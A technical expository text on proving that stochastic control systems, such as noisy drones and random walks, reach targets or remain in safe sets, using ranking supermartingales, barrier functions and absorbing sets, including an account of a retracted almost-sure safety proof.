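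### From programs to controllers

Ranking supermartingales come from computer science, where the target is the end of a program. To prove that an ordinary program halts, programmers look for a quantity that falls at every step and cannot fall forever. Ferrer Fioriti and Hermanns, in *Probabilistic Termination*, give a loop that has no such quantity. At each pass the program tosses a coin and lowers a counter n by 1 only on heads. On tails the state stays the same, so nothing falls. But n falls by 0.5 per pass on average, so V = n is a ranking supermartingale with ε = 0.5, and a loop that starts at n = 10 takes 20 passes on average.

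The underlying idea goes back to F. G. Foster's work on Markov chains. Ferrer Fioriti and Hermanns credit Olivier Bournez and Florent Garnier with first connecting it to program termination. In 2013 Aleksandar Chakarov and Sriram Sankaranarayanan introduced ranking supermartingales for programs, and Lechner and colleagues later applied them to controllers.

The stochastic Lyapunov functions of control theory must be zero throughout the target and positive outside it, and must decrease on average, but the decrease can be arbitrarily small. Lechner and colleagues drop the requirement of being exactly zero, which would be hard for a neural network to meet, and instead require an average decrease of at least a fixed amount ε. This requirement also gives the time bounds, which the older certificates do not provide.

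### What the certificate leaves open

None of these bounds guarantees that the system will arrive by a particular time. In the example with V(x₀) = 12, if the battery lasts 300 steps, the better of the two bounds still allows up to 40 per cent of flights to run out of power before reaching the target.

The certificate also does not restrict the route. For the drone without brakes, V(x) = x + 0.3 is nonnegative at all states up to the drone's arrival and falls by 0.5 per step on average, so the expected time from x = 10 is at most 10.3/0.5 = 20.6 steps. If the strip between 4 and 5 metres is forbidden airspace, the drone enters it on every flight, but V is still a valid certificate. Guaranteeing that the system reaches T while avoiding an unsafe set requires further conditions on V.

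The same drone flies back out of T within two steps. The second condition applies only outside T, so it does not limit what happens after arrival. Lechner and colleagues can conclude that the system stays in the target because they assume that no disturbance can push it out. Anyone who uses their theorem has to establish that assumption separately.

### A walk that always arrives but takes infinitely long on average

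A ranking supermartingale proves that a system reaches its target with probability one and that the average arrival time is finite. Some systems have only the first property. Suppose a drone has lost its position signal and each gust pushes it one metre left or right with equal probability. Its position is then a symmetric random walk on the integers.

Let q be the probability that the drone ever reaches 0 from position 1. It moves to 0 on the first step with probability ½. Otherwise it moves to 2 and must get from 2 to 1 and then from 1 to 0, each with probability q. Therefore q = ½ + ½q², which rearranges to (q − 1)² = 0, so q = 1.

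Now let e be the expected time from 1 to 0. By the same reasoning, e = 1 + ½ · 0 + ½ · 2e = 1 + e. No finite number satisfies this equation, so e is infinite. The probability that the drone has still not reached 0 is about 8 per cent after 100 steps, 0.8 per cent after 10,000 and 0.08 per cent after a million. These probabilities tend to zero, but so slowly that their sum is infinite. The gambler in Abate and Ichtchenko's casino follows the same walk while solvent, so the gambler is certain to fall into debt but takes infinitely long on average to do so.

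No ranking supermartingale can exist for this walk, because it would put a finite bound, V(x₀)/ε, on the expected time to reach 0, which is infinite. A slight change to the system makes one possible. If the gusts push the drone towards 0 with probability 0.51, V(x) = |x| falls by 0.02 per step on average, so the drone reaches 0 from position 1 in at most 50 steps on average. If the gusts are symmetric but a wall at position 1,000 always sends the drone back to 999, V(x) = x(2,000 − x) falls by exactly 1 per step on average, and the expected time from position 1 is 1,999 steps.

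The wall works because it leaves finitely many states. *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (Akshay, Bansal and Mahla, 2026) proves that a finite system under a fixed policy has a ranking supermartingale exactly when it reaches the target almost surely from every state. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the system before anyone fixes the policy.) The expected arrival time is such a function with ε = 1, because it falls by one on average with each step. A similar result holds for continuous dynamics on a closed and bounded set of states with an open target. If the system reaches the target almost surely from every state, there is a fixed N such that, from any starting state, it arrives within N steps with probability at least one half. The expected time is then at most 2N. A system like the random walk is therefore possible only when the state space is unbounded.

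Computing the expected arrival time requires the exact transition probabilities. Akshay and colleagues also show that sampled transitions cannot replace them. Suppose the only transition towards the target has probability one in a million. Until a sample contains it, the data look the same as data from a system that never arrives. A method that must succeed with probability 0.95 then needs about three million samples, and more if the transition is rarer. So no fixed number of samples is enough for all systems of a given size. For the same reason, sampling cannot verify a proposed V. Knowing a lower bound on all nonzero transition probabilities removes this obstacle.

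With such a bound, one can estimate the probabilities, compute V for the estimated system and use it for the real one. If V never exceeds B and the estimates are off by η in total, the expected fall in V shrinks by at most Bη. Akshay and colleagues tested this on seven small systems. In three of them Bη was too large for the theorem to guarantee anything, but V was a valid certificate for the real system in all seven.

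### A pair of functions that always exists

A certificate that covers the random walk cannot require a fixed expected decrease. *On Certificates for Almost Sure Reachability in Stochastic Systems* (Kordabad, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) uses two functions that together form such a certificate.

The *drift function* V is nonnegative and tends to infinity as the state goes to infinity. Its expected value does not rise outside some closed and bounded set C. V therefore rules out an escape to infinity, but it does not guarantee progress towards T, because its expected value may stay level.

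The *variant function* U measures the remaining distance to T and is zero or negative only inside T. In each region where V ≤ r, U is at most H(r). From every state in that region with U > 0, U falls by at least δ in one step with probability at least p(r) > 0. Otherwise U may rise, and its expected value may also increase.

Together, V and U prove that the system almost surely reaches the target. Because of V, the trajectory almost surely returns infinitely often to some region V ≤ r. From there, at most H(r)/δ + 1 successful steps in a row bring U down to zero. These steps might take the system out of the region, but V seldom jumps far above its expected value, so the probability of completing the run has a positive lower bound. Since the system gets infinitely many attempts, one of them almost surely succeeds.

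For the random walk with steps uniform on [−1, 1] and the target |x| < 2, Kordabad and colleagues choose V(x) = |x| and U(x) = |x| − 1. When |x| ≥ 1, the expected value of |x| after one step equals its current value. When U(x) > 0, |x| falls by at least 0.5 in one step with probability one quarter.

Neither function is enough alone. A drone that never moves satisfies the condition on V but never arrives. *Sum-of-Squares Certificates for Almost-Sure Reachability of Stochastic Polynomial Systems* (Kordabad, Majumdar and Soudjani, 2025) gives an example of a system that has a valid variant function but may never reach the target. The system is x(t+1) = x(t) + x(t)²w(t), with w uniform on [−1, 1] and the same target, and the variant function is U(x) = x² − 1. From any start with |x| > 4, there is a probability of at least e⁻², or about 13.5 per cent, that the distance from 0 more than doubles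 at every step forever.

Both papers allow the fall δ to depend on r as well, and state that a suitable pair exists exactly when the system reaches the target almost surely from every state. But the conditions are too weak if δ can depend on r. For example, a symmetric random walk on 1, 2, 3, … that always steps from 1 to 2 never reaches the target 0. The functions V(x) = x and U(x) = 1/(1 + x), with U(0) = 0, still satisfy all the conditions, because U falls whenever the walk moves away from 0. Requiring one δ for all r excludes this case, and systems that do reach the target still have a suitable pair.

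*Sound and Complete Proof Rules for Probabilistic Termination* (Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana, 2024) proves the corresponding result for programs with discrete random choices, a problem that had been open for 40 years. The proof shows why a drift function V always exists. If the states are numbered 1, 2, 3, …, the probability of visiting a state numbered above n before the program ends does not rise in expectation along a run, and if the program ends almost surely, this probability tends to zero as n grows. V is the sum of these probabilities over a sequence n₁, n₂, … that grows fast enough to keep the sum finite. V grows without limit as the state number increases, because at a state numbered above n_k the first k terms all equal 1.

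Writing down this V requires already knowing how the program behaves. Whether a program terminates is undecidable, so any algorithm for finding certificates will fail in some cases where one exists.

### When polynomials are not enough

In practice, a computer searches for V within a family of functions, usually polynomials of limited degree. That family may contain no certificate, even for a simple system. For the random walk with uniform steps, the expected value of x² rises by 1/3 at every step, and adding linear and constant terms does not change this, so the walk has no quadratic drift function, although |x| is a valid one.

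Kordabad and colleagues also construct a system for which polynomials of every degree fail. It has two positive coordinates:

ξ(t+1) = ½ ξ(t) (1 + η(t) + w(t)),  η(t+1) = ½ η(t),

with w uniform on [−1, 1]. The target is the square where both are below 1. While η is large, it multiplies ξ by a large factor at every step. From ξ = η = 1,024, η takes ten steps to come down to 1, and by then ξ is at least 2⁵⁵, about 4 × 10¹⁶. Starting from 2ⁱ instead, ξ grows to at least 2 to the power i(i+1)/2. A polynomial in the starting values grows only like a fixed power of 2ⁱ, so for large i any candidate V ends up higher than it began.

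The logarithm grows slowly enough to avoid this problem, so V = ln(1 + ξ) + η² is a valid drift function. Outside the target, V falls by more than 0.2 per step on average, which makes it a ranking supermartingale. The search fails only because it is limited to polynomials.

For linear systems x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bw(t), Kordabad and colleagues determine which case applies from the matrices, mainly from the spectral radius of A (the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues). If the spectral radius is below 1, as for the drone that halves its error, quadratic certificates exist for any bounded open target around the origin. If it is above 1, the system does not reach such a target almost surely from every state. If it is exactly 1, the answer depends on the finer structure of A and on the directions in which the noise acts. A random walk has spectral radius 1. It almost surely comes back near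 its starting point in one or two dimensions, but may never return in three. Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana give an explicit proof for the two-dimensional walk, which earlier supermartingale methods could not handle.

The 2025 sum-of-squares paper restricts the drift and variant functions to polynomials so that software can search for them automatically. A polynomial that is a sum of squares, such as x² − 2xy + 2y² = (x − y)² + y², is never negative, and standard optimisation software can look for such a decomposition. The program searches for a drift function V whose expected change is at most λ − γ|x|², with γ > 0. For the variant function, it replaces "with positive probability" with "for every disturbance in a small ball", and adjusts the size of the ball as it searches. Because some unknowns multiply each other, the program fixes one group while optimising the other, and then swaps. Kordabad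 and colleagues found certificates for two nonlinear examples this way. If the search fails, the system may still reach its target.

The condition on V is stricter than the theorem requires. Far from the origin, λ − γ|x|² is below −1, so V is a ranking supermartingale for a large enough ball, and the average time to return to that ball is finite. The search therefore cannot certify the symmetric random walk, whose average return time is infinite, whatever the degree of the polynomials.

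### Continuous time

Engineers often model continuously moving physical systems in small time steps. Kordabad, Majumdar and Soudjani (2026) show in *Almost Sure Reachability in Continuous-time Stochastic Systems* that such a model may not reach a target with probability one even when the continuous system does. Their example is a particle in a landscape with two valleys, at −1 and +1. At position x, the slope pushes the particle with velocity 4x − 4x³, and random noise also moves it. In continuous time, the particle almost surely reaches a small interval around +1 from any starting point.

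The simplest discretisation, the Euler–Maruyama method, moves the particle by this velocity times the time step Δt, plus noise. With Δt = 0.01, a particle at x = 10 jumps to about −30 and then to about 1,000, because each step overshoots the valleys by more than the last. Without noise, |x| grows at every step once it exceeds √(1 + 1/(2Δt)), or about 7.1 here, and at least doubles at every step once it exceeds 8.7. A particle that starts in one of the valleys is extremely unlikely to get that far, since the noise in one step has a standard deviation of only 0.06. But the discrete model no longer reaches the target with probability one from every state, so no certificate for that property can exist.

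Kordabad and colleagues therefore state the conditions directly for the continuous system. They replace the expected change of V over one step with its expected rate of change, and they require U to fall with positive probability over a time window whose length may depend on r. For the particle, V(x) = x² has the expected rate of change 8x² − 8x⁴ + 0.4, which is negative whenever |x| exceeds 1.03. The particle therefore cannot escape to infinity, and noise can push it from one valley to the other.

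## Remaining in a safe set

The noise that carries the particle into the valley at +1 will eventually carry it out again. Noise that helps a system reach a target usually makes it harder to remain in a safe set S, because reaching the target takes only one favorable push, while remaining in S means never being pushed out.

### Absorbing sets

Suppose a drone flies down a corridor with walls 1 metre to either side of the centre line. Its policy corrects small errors well and large ones badly. At each step its distance x from the centre line, in metres, is replaced by its square, and a gust w shifts the result:

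x(t+1) = x(t)·|x(t)| + w(t),

with w uniform on [−0.1, 0.1]. An error of 0.5 metres shrinks to 0.25, but an error of 0.95 shrinks only to 0.90. The safe set S is |x| ≤ 1.

To find the starting points from which the drone almost surely never leaves S, one can trim S repeatedly. Tkachev and Abate (2012), in *Characterization and computation of infinite-horizon specifications over Markov processes*, remove every state from which the next step has a positive probability of leaving S. They then repeat this on the set that remains, and so on. In the corridor, this leaves |x| ≤ 0.949, then 0.921, then 0.906. The limit is 0.887, because 0.887² + 0.1 ≈ 0.887.

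The remaining set is absorbing, meaning that from any state in it, the next state is also in it with probability one. Tkachev and Abate prove that it is the largest absorbing subset of S and contains exactly the states from which the system remains in S almost surely. Proving almost-sure safety therefore means finding an absorbing subset of S that contains the starting state. A drone that starts at 0.9 metres is outside the remaining set because four strong gusts in the same direction would push it past the wall.

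The trimming depends on which gusts are possible, not on how likely they are. If gusts stronger than 0.05 occurred only once in a million steps, the limit would still be 0.887. In control engineering, a robust invariant set is a set that the system cannot leave under any possible disturbance. When the closed loop is continuous and the sets are closed, a robust invariant set is the same as an absorbing set.

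If S is closed and bounded and has no absorbing subset, the system has zero probability of remaining in it forever. Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, prove this for disturbances that fill a closed and bounded range, and Tkachev and Abate prove it for any system whose transition probabilities vary continuously with the state. In the corridor, let b be the maximum gust strength. The subset |x| ≤ r is absorbing only if r² + b ≤ r, which is possible only if b is at most 0.25. With b = 0.25, a drone that starts within 0.5 metres of the centre line stays within that distance forever, but with b = 0.26 it almost surely leaves S wherever it starts. Leaving may take extremely long, because a drone that starts on the centre line needs at least 27 steps to leave, many of them with gusts of nearly full strength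 in the same direction.

A better policy can create an absorbing set, but only if the hardware can keep the system inside it. *Quantitative model-checking of controlled discrete-time Markov processes* (2014) extends the result to systems whose policy is not yet fixed. A policy can keep the system in S with positive probability only if S contains a set in which some policy can keep the system with certainty. If the drone's motors are too weak to hold it anywhere in the corridor against the strongest gust, training cannot create an absorbing set there.

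Wu and colleagues give a lower bound on the probability that a system starting outside the absorbing set enters it before leaving S. Their method applies when the range of the disturbances is known but their distribution is not. They first compute a robust invariant set from the dynamics and this range. They then use sampled disturbances to certify that the system enters this set within K steps, without leaving S first, with probability at least (1 − ε)ᴷ. Once inside, the system is safe forever. If the certificate has 20 adjustable coefficients, ε is 0.001 and the method may fail with probability one in a million, their formula requires about 68,000 samples. For K = 10, the guaranteed probability is then 99 per cent.

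### Why a small chance of exit is enough

Suppose that from every state in S, the system leaves S at the next step with probability at least δ. It then survives n steps with probability at most

(1 − δ)ⁿ,

which tends to zero as n grows, so the system almost surely leaves S. If δ is one in a million, the chance of surviving a million steps is at most about 37 per cent, and the chance of surviving five million is at most 0.7 per cent. A controller that acts 50 times a second takes a million steps in about five and a half hours.

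Tkachev and Abate show that if the probability of remaining in the safe set for m steps is at most some ρ < 1 from every state, the probability of remaining for km steps is at most ρᵏ. This bound holds even if the system cannot leave in a single step.

Gaussian disturbances of fixed strength meet this condition in every bounded safe set. The drone that halves its error leaves the region |x| ≤ 0.3 with probability at least 0.0027 per step. If the limit is 1 metre, this lower bound δ is about 1.5 × 10⁻²³. It is still positive, so the drone almost surely leaves that region eventually. But if it starts at the centre, the probability that it leaves within a billion steps is below one in a hundred million.

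The drone is certain to leave eventually only because the Gaussian model allows gusts of more than 0.5 metres, or five standard deviations. Weaker gusts cannot push it past 1 metre. The model predicts one such strong gust in about 1.7 million steps, and checking that figure would take many millions of recorded steps. If an engineer cuts the Gaussian off at five standard deviations or below, the region |x| ≤ 1 becomes absorbing, but this guarantee relies on real gusts staying within the cut-off. With a cut-off at six, a run of strong gusts in one direction can still carry the drone out, so exit remains certain.

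Tkachev and Abate use the same argument to show how sensitive the probability of staying in S forever is to small changes in the model. Take a system that stays in S forever with probability one. At each step, with some small probability, replace its normal transition with a random jump that may land outside S. The probability of staying in S forever then drops from one to zero, however small the probability of a jump. A model can therefore be accurate to nine decimal places at every step and still be wrong about whether the system remains in S forever.

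Policies that sample their actions have the same problem. If a policy adds Gaussian noise to its action and the action can move the state arbitrarily far, the system almost surely leaves any bounded safe set, even without wind. Real motors have a maximum thrust, which bounds the noise, but in every state a Gaussian policy still has some chance of choosing an action close to any that the motors can perform. An absorbing set would therefore have to be safe under every possible sequence of actions. Training changes only how likely each action is, so it cannot enlarge this set. Confining the noise to a narrow band around the trained action avoids the problem.

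### Stochastic barrier functions

When certainty is unavailable, a stochastic barrier function can still prove that the system remains safe with probability at least p. Chatterjee and colleagues require a continuous function V with four properties:

1. V(x) ≥ 0 at every state.
2. V(x) ≤ 1 at every permitted starting state.
3. V(x) ≥ 1/(1 − p) at every unsafe state.
4. Wherever V(x) ≤ 1/(1 − p), the expected value of V one step later is at most V(x).

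To become unsafe, the system has to raise V from at most 1 to at least 1/(1 − p), although V does not rise on average. Follow V along a trajectory and freeze it when it first reaches 1/(1 − p). The frozen process is a nonnegative supermartingale, so by the maximal inequality it reaches that level with probability at most

V(x₀) / (1/(1 − p)) ≤ 1 − p.

The system therefore remains safe forever with probability at least p.

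For example, suppose a drone takes off from a platform 5 metres above the ground and climbs 1 metre per step on average, with Gaussian gusts of standard deviation 1 metre:

x(t+1) = x(t) + 1 + w(t).

The safe set is x ≥ 0. The function V(x) = e^(10 − 2x) equals 1 at the start and exceeds e¹⁰, about 22,000, below the ground. The expected value of V after one step is V(x) · e⁻² · E[e^(−2w)]. The last factor is e² for this Gaussian, so V stays constant on average. The probability that the drone never hits the ground is therefore at least 1 − e⁻¹⁰, or 99.995 per cent.

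Here the guarantee covers all time even though the noise is unbounded, because the safe set has no ceiling. The chance of hitting the ground at the next step is about one in a billion at 5 metres and shrinks as the drone climbs, so no single δ works for all heights. *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues, 2023) states that unbounded disturbances eventually force a system out of a bounded set. *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (Mestres, Werner and colleagues, 2025) cites that remark but omits the word "bounded", and the climbing drone is a counterexample to this version.

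A system with unbounded noise can still remain in a bounded set forever with positive probability if the noise weakens in the right place. The system x(t+1) = 0.1(1 + w(t))x(t) from the earlier comparison has the absorbing set {0}, where the noise vanishes. Using V proportional to x², which falls on average at every step, we can show that a trajectory starting at 0.01 stays within |x| ≤ 0.1 forever with probability at least 0.99.

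The conditions exclude p = 1, because 1/(1 − p) would be infinite and V takes only finite values. Proving safety with certainty requires a V that equals zero at the start. A nonnegative quantity with mean zero is zero almost surely, so V would have to stay at zero, and the states where V is zero would form an absorbing set.

If the system has a chance of at least δ > 0 of leaving from every safe state, no stochastic barrier function exists for any p above zero. The probability of remaining safe forever is zero, but a barrier function would prove that it is at least p. Any candidate V violates the fourth condition where it is lowest in the safe set. Let m be that lowest value, which is at most 1. From a state where V = m, the next value is at least 1/(1 − p) if the system leaves and at least m otherwise, so the expected value rises by at least δ(1/(1 − p) − m), which is positive.

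*Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems* (2024) presents a method for neural-network controllers that first tries to prove that the system is safe almost surely. If that fails, the method computes lower and upper bounds on the probability of safety, over infinite time or a fixed number of steps.

### Safety for a fixed number of steps

Most missions end, and over N steps a small expected rise in the certificate does little harm. The usual finite-horizon conditions, which *Stochastic Barrier Certificates in the Presence of Dynamic Obstacles* (2026) sets out, use a nonnegative function B that is at least 1 at unsafe states and at most η at the start. From any safe state, B may rise by at most β per step on average. Then

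P(safe for N steps) ≥ 1 − (η + βN).

The proof adds β(N − t), the most that B can be expected to rise in the remaining steps, to B(x(t)). This sum, frozen when the system leaves S, is a nonnegative supermartingale. It starts at no more than η + βN and reaches at least 1 if the system becomes unsafe by step N, so by the maximal inequality the probability of becoming unsafe by then is at most η + βN. *Refined Barrier Conditions for Finite-Time Safety and Reach-Avoid Guarantees in Stochastic Systems* (2025) credits Steinhardt and Tedrake with bringing barrier certificates of this type to finite horizons in 2012, and cites work by Kushner from 1967.

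The bound's usefulness depends heavily on B. For example, the drone that halves its error starts at the centre, with limits at 1 metre and Gaussian gusts of standard deviation 0.1. With B(x) = x², the expected next value of B is 0.25x² + 0.01, so β = 0.01. The bound guarantees at least a 50 per cent chance of staying within the limits for 50 steps, but gives no guarantee for 100.

Part of the loss comes from treating every state as if B could rise by 0.01, although B usually falls in states away from the centre. *A Barrier Function Approach to Finite-Time Stochastic System Verification and Control* (Santoyo, Dutreix and Coogan, 2019) therefore lets the limit on the expected change depend on the state. Cosner and colleagues also account for the shrinkage, and their theorem gives 0.99ᴺ for this drone, or 37 per cent after 100 steps.

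If we instead choose B(x) = e^(25(x² − 1)), the value at the centre is 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ and β is about 5.8 × 10⁻¹². The same linear formula then guarantees a probability of more than 99.4 per cent of staying safe for a billion steps. The policy and the noise are unchanged, so the earlier figure of zero was due entirely to the choice of certificate.

A weak lower bound therefore does not show that a policy is unsafe. That requires a low upper bound on the probability of safety, and *Refined Barrier Conditions* derives upper bounds for discrete-time systems. If the lower bound is 40 per cent and the upper bound is 45 per cent, the policy itself needs to be improved, whereas if the upper bound is 99.9 per cent, a better B may be enough to raise the lower bound.

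Software can search for B within a chosen family of functions. *StochasticBarrier.jl* (2026) presents a toolbox that does this for systems with Gaussian noise, using polynomials or piecewise constant functions. *Piecewise Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2025) optimises the policy and B together, so the search can change the drone's behaviour as well as the proof.

### A proof of certainty that failed

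Many controllers enforce safety while they run. The designer chooses a function h, called a control barrier function, that is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary, and the controller may pick only actions that satisfy a condition on h. Without noise, the condition dh/dt ≥ −h is enough to keep the system in the safe set, because h then shrinks no faster than e⁻ᵗ and never reaches zero.

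Clark (2020), in *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems*, which appeared in a journal in 2021, extended this to systems in continuous time with Brownian noise, the continuous counterpart of a random walk. The paper replaced dh/dt with the expected rate of change of h, and stated that a system which satisfies

expected rate of change of h ≥ −h

whenever h > 0 remains safe with probability one. This is the stochastic zero control barrier function. At least five later papers relied on the guarantee.

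A stochastic zero-control barrier function does not guarantee that a system stays in its safe set with probability one. *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023), which corrects the earlier claim that it does, gives a counterexample with no controller. Let x be a Brownian motion, let the safe set be x ≥ 0, and let h(x) = x. The barrier condition requires the expected rate of change of h to be at least −h. That rate is zero, so the condition holds throughout the safe set. Yet x does not stay positive. Starting from 1, it reaches zero by time 1 with probability 32 per cent and by time 100 with probability 92 per cent.

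In *Safety-Critical Control of Stochastic Systems using Stochastic Control Barrier Functions*, Wang, Meng and colleagues (2021) had already treated zero barriers as giving a probability of safety rather than certainty. In *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems With Quantitative Evaluation of Probability*, Nishimura and Hoshino (2022) had pointed out that Clark's theorem contradicted another published result. They also gave an example in which the controller cancels the push towards the boundary but leaves the noise in place.

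The error in Clark's proof was in an induction. The proof compared h with a simpler process over a sequence of time intervals, which began and ended when h crossed a fixed level θ. The comparison held on the first interval, and if it held on one interval it held on the next. This proves the result for all time only if the intervals together cover all time. But Brownian motion crosses a level infinitely often immediately after touching it. As So and colleagues show, all the crossing times after the start therefore coincide, so the infinitely many later intervals have no length and the induction covers only the time until h first touches θ.

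Clark had used the same induction for reciprocal control barrier functions, which tend to infinity at the boundary of the safe set. The standard choice is B = 1/h. The conclusion still holds for these functions, as So and colleagues show with a new proof. In a simple case, the expected rate of change of B is at most a constant c, so the probability that B reaches a level K by time t is at most (B(x₀) + ct)/K. To leave the safe set, B would have to pass every level K, and this bound goes to zero as K grows, so the probability of leaving by time t is zero.

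Putting B = 1/h into this condition gives the repaired version for h. Let μ be the expected rate of change of h and σ the strength of the noise in h. So and colleagues require

μ − σ²/h ≥ −h² α(h),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The right-hand side vanishes at the boundary, so close to it μ has to be at least about σ²/h. With σ = 1, the controller must push inward at a rate of about 10 when h is 0.1, about 100 when h is 0.01, and without limit as h tends to zero. No real motor can do this. Nishimura and Hoshino reach the same conclusion: the control input generally has to diverge at the boundary unless the noise vanishes there.

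Even an unlimited push has to grow fast enough near the boundary. So and colleagues consider μ/σ² = γ/hᵖ, where p is now an exponent rather than a probability. If p < 1 and the noise does not fade, the system reaches the boundary with positive probability, even though the push becomes infinite there. If p > 1, or if p = 1 and γ is at least ½, the system never reaches it. According to the lemma, h also stays above some positive level on each trajectory, but this fails for p = 1 and γ = ½. In that case, h comes arbitrarily close to zero without reaching it, just as a two-dimensional Brownian motion comes arbitrarily close to a point but almost surely never hits it.

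### Controllers that act in steps

A digital controller cannot use even this repair, because it holds each action until the next update and cannot react to a gust in between. Cosner and colleagues point out that continuous-time models in effect assume a controller with infinite bandwidth. If the noise is Brownian and acts in every direction, the state has at least some fixed positive chance of leaving a bounded safe set during each interval between updates, whatever the action. The state is then certain to leave eventually, and the designer is again limited to guarantees over a fixed number of steps.

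Mestres and colleagues derive such a guarantee from a condition on each step. Their controller picks an action for which h(x(t+1)) ≥ αh(x(t)) holds with probability at least 1 − δ, where α is a constant between 0 and 1. The system then remains safe for N steps with probability at least (1 − δ)ᴺ. To guarantee a 99 per cent probability of remaining safe for 1,000 steps, δ must be about one in 100,000.

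A δ this small is hard to verify when the distribution of the noise is unknown. If only the mean and variance of the margin h(x(t+1)) − αh(x(t)) are known, the test that Mestres and colleagues derive from Cantelli's inequality requires the mean to be about 315 standard deviations above zero. If the margin were known to be Gaussian, 4.3 standard deviations would be enough. They also derive tests that use samples of the noise and try the method on a four-legged robot.

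A controller that checks safety only at the average next position can also overestimate how safe it is. Suppose h(x) = 1 − x² and the next position has mean m and standard deviation s. The value of h at the mean position is 1 − m², but the expected value of h is 1 − m² − s², so the controller overestimates its safety by s² at every step. Cosner and colleagues subtract a correction for this, and test the resulting controller on systems that include a simulated four-legged robot on a narrow path.

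Both methods assume that the controller knows the current state. *Stochastic Control Barrier Functions under State Estimation* (Lin and Egerstedt, 2026) drops this assumption and bounds the probability of safety over a finite time when the sensors are noisy too. Its controller adapts to how uncertain its estimate of the state is.

The choice of certificate matters here as much as it did for the drone in the corridor. *Safety-Critical Control for Discrete-time Stochastic Systems with Flexible Safe Bounds* (Fushimi, Hoshino and Nishimura, 2025) shows that the standard bounds for Gaussian noise amount to using a linear function of h, and replaces it with other decreasing functions. The exponential barrier above is one such function, e^(−25h) with h = 1 − x². The paper also covers unbounded safe sets, which matter for avoiding obstacles because the safe region is everything outside the obstacle.

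## Reaching a set and then remaining in it

A ranking supermartingale puts no condition on what happens inside the target T. It is still enough if T is absorbing, because a system that reaches T then remains there. The problem is harder if noise can push the system out of T.

### Assuming that the system cannot leave the target

Lechner and colleagues treat only the easier case, since their theorem assumes that the target is closed under the dynamics. Akshay and colleagues restate the theorem as a result about reaching alone. Lechner and colleagues argue that the assumption is realistic because systems usually have weak dynamics near their stable points, and they cite work on noise-free systems that makes a similar assumption.

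That defence is more convincing for noise-free systems, whose motion dies away near a stable point, than for a drone that gusts keep disturbing. With slightly stronger gusts, the drone that halves its error could leave the same target. Whether the assumption holds therefore depends on the combination of policy, noise and target size.

Ansaripour and colleagues object that for a pendulum balanced upright, the assumption presupposes a policy that already balances it. Suppose the target in their pendulum model contains the states with an angle within 0.2 radians of the vertical and an angular velocity of at most 0.2 radians per second. With the motor off, a pendulum at rest at 0.2 radians tips out of the target at the next step, whatever the disturbance. To keep it in, the policy must give it an angular velocity of between 0.1 and 0.2 radians per second back towards the vertical. The motor is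 strong enough to do this, but a policy that does it at every edge of the target already balances the pendulum.

### Why a steady average fall is not enough

Requiring V to fall inside the target as well does not guarantee that the system remains there. A nonnegative function cannot fall by a fixed amount on average at every state, so V would have to be allowed to become negative. Chakarov and colleagues show with a chain called MOONWALK that the system may then fail to stay below any level of V.

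The states of MOONWALK are 0, −1, −2 and so on. From 0 the chain always moves to −1. From −k, for k ≥ 1, it jumps back to 0 with probability 1/(2(k + 1)) and otherwise moves to −(k + 1). With V(x) = x, a jump from −k raises V by k, but the jump probability shrinks with k so that V falls by exactly 0.5 on average at every state below 0. After n steps, the average position is at or below −n/2.

Even so, the chain almost surely returns to 0 infinitely often. The probability that a descent reaches −100 before the chain jumps back is about 11 per cent, and for −10,000 it is about 1.1 per cent. This probability tends to zero as the level falls, so every descent almost surely ends. The average position keeps falling only because a few descents become extremely long. For any level below 0, the probability that the chain eventually stays below it forever is zero.

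The missing condition is that V may change by at most some constant C in any possible step, which Chakarov and colleagues call bounded increase. If V also falls on average by at least c > 0 at every state, then for any given level, V almost surely ends up below that level and stays there.

A walk on all the integers shows why. It moves up by 1 with probability 0.4 and down by 1 with probability 0.6, so V(x) = x falls by 0.2 per step on average. The function 1.2ˣ is positive, and each step multiplies its average by 0.4 × 1.2 + 0.6/1.2 = 0.98. The probability that a walk starting from 0 is at or above 0 after t steps is therefore at most 0.98ᵗ. Summing over t, the expected number of steps at or above 0 is at most 50, so the walk almost surely has a last such step. The same argument works for any other level. Chakarov and colleagues prove that such an exponential function always exists under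 bounded increase. The argument fails in MOONWALK because of the long jumps. At −20, for instance, 1.2ˣ is 0.026, but its average after one step is 0.045.

Bounded increase is sufficient but not necessary. Chakarov and colleagues also consider a version of MOONWALK that jumps from −k back to 0 with probability 1/(2(k + 1)²). The jumps are as long as before, but each descent now has a 72 per cent chance of never ending. The probability of at least N returns to 0 is 0.28ᴺ, so the chain almost surely returns only finitely many times.

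### The additive and geometric rules

Most targets are bounded regions, and for these it is more useful to keep V nonnegative and allow it to stay level inside T. The additive persistence rule of Chakarov and colleagues requires a constant c > 0 and a function V such that:

1. V(x) ≥ 0 at every state x.
2. At every state in T, the expected next value of V is at most V(x).
3. At every state outside T, the expected next value of V is at most V(x) − c.

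The system then almost surely reaches T and eventually remains there. The paper's additive rules have c < 0, which must be a misprint. With c = −1, V could rise by 1 per step outside T, so a drone flying away from T at one metre per step would satisfy the third condition with V as its distance from T. The paper also requires V to have a positive lower bound outside T, but this follows from the other conditions, because V cannot be negative and so must be at least c to fall by c on average.

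The proof adds up the average falls in V, as for ranking supermartingales, but does not freeze V on arrival. It therefore counts all the steps outside T, including those in later excursions:

E[steps outside T] ≤ V(x₀)/c.

V does not rise on average inside T, so time spent there cannot offset the falls outside T. The number of steps outside T has a finite average, so it is finite almost surely. After the last such step, the system stays in T forever.

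Chakarov and colleagues apply the rule to a number y between 0 and 1 that changes at each step to y² or 2y − y² with equal probability. They use V(y) = y(1 − y), which falls by V² per step on average. Let T contain the numbers up to 0.05 and those from 0.95 upwards. Outside T, V is at least 0.0475, so it falls by at least about 0.00226 per step on average. Starting from 0.3, the number therefore spends at most about 93 steps outside T on average. The proof does not require knowing which end the number will approach.

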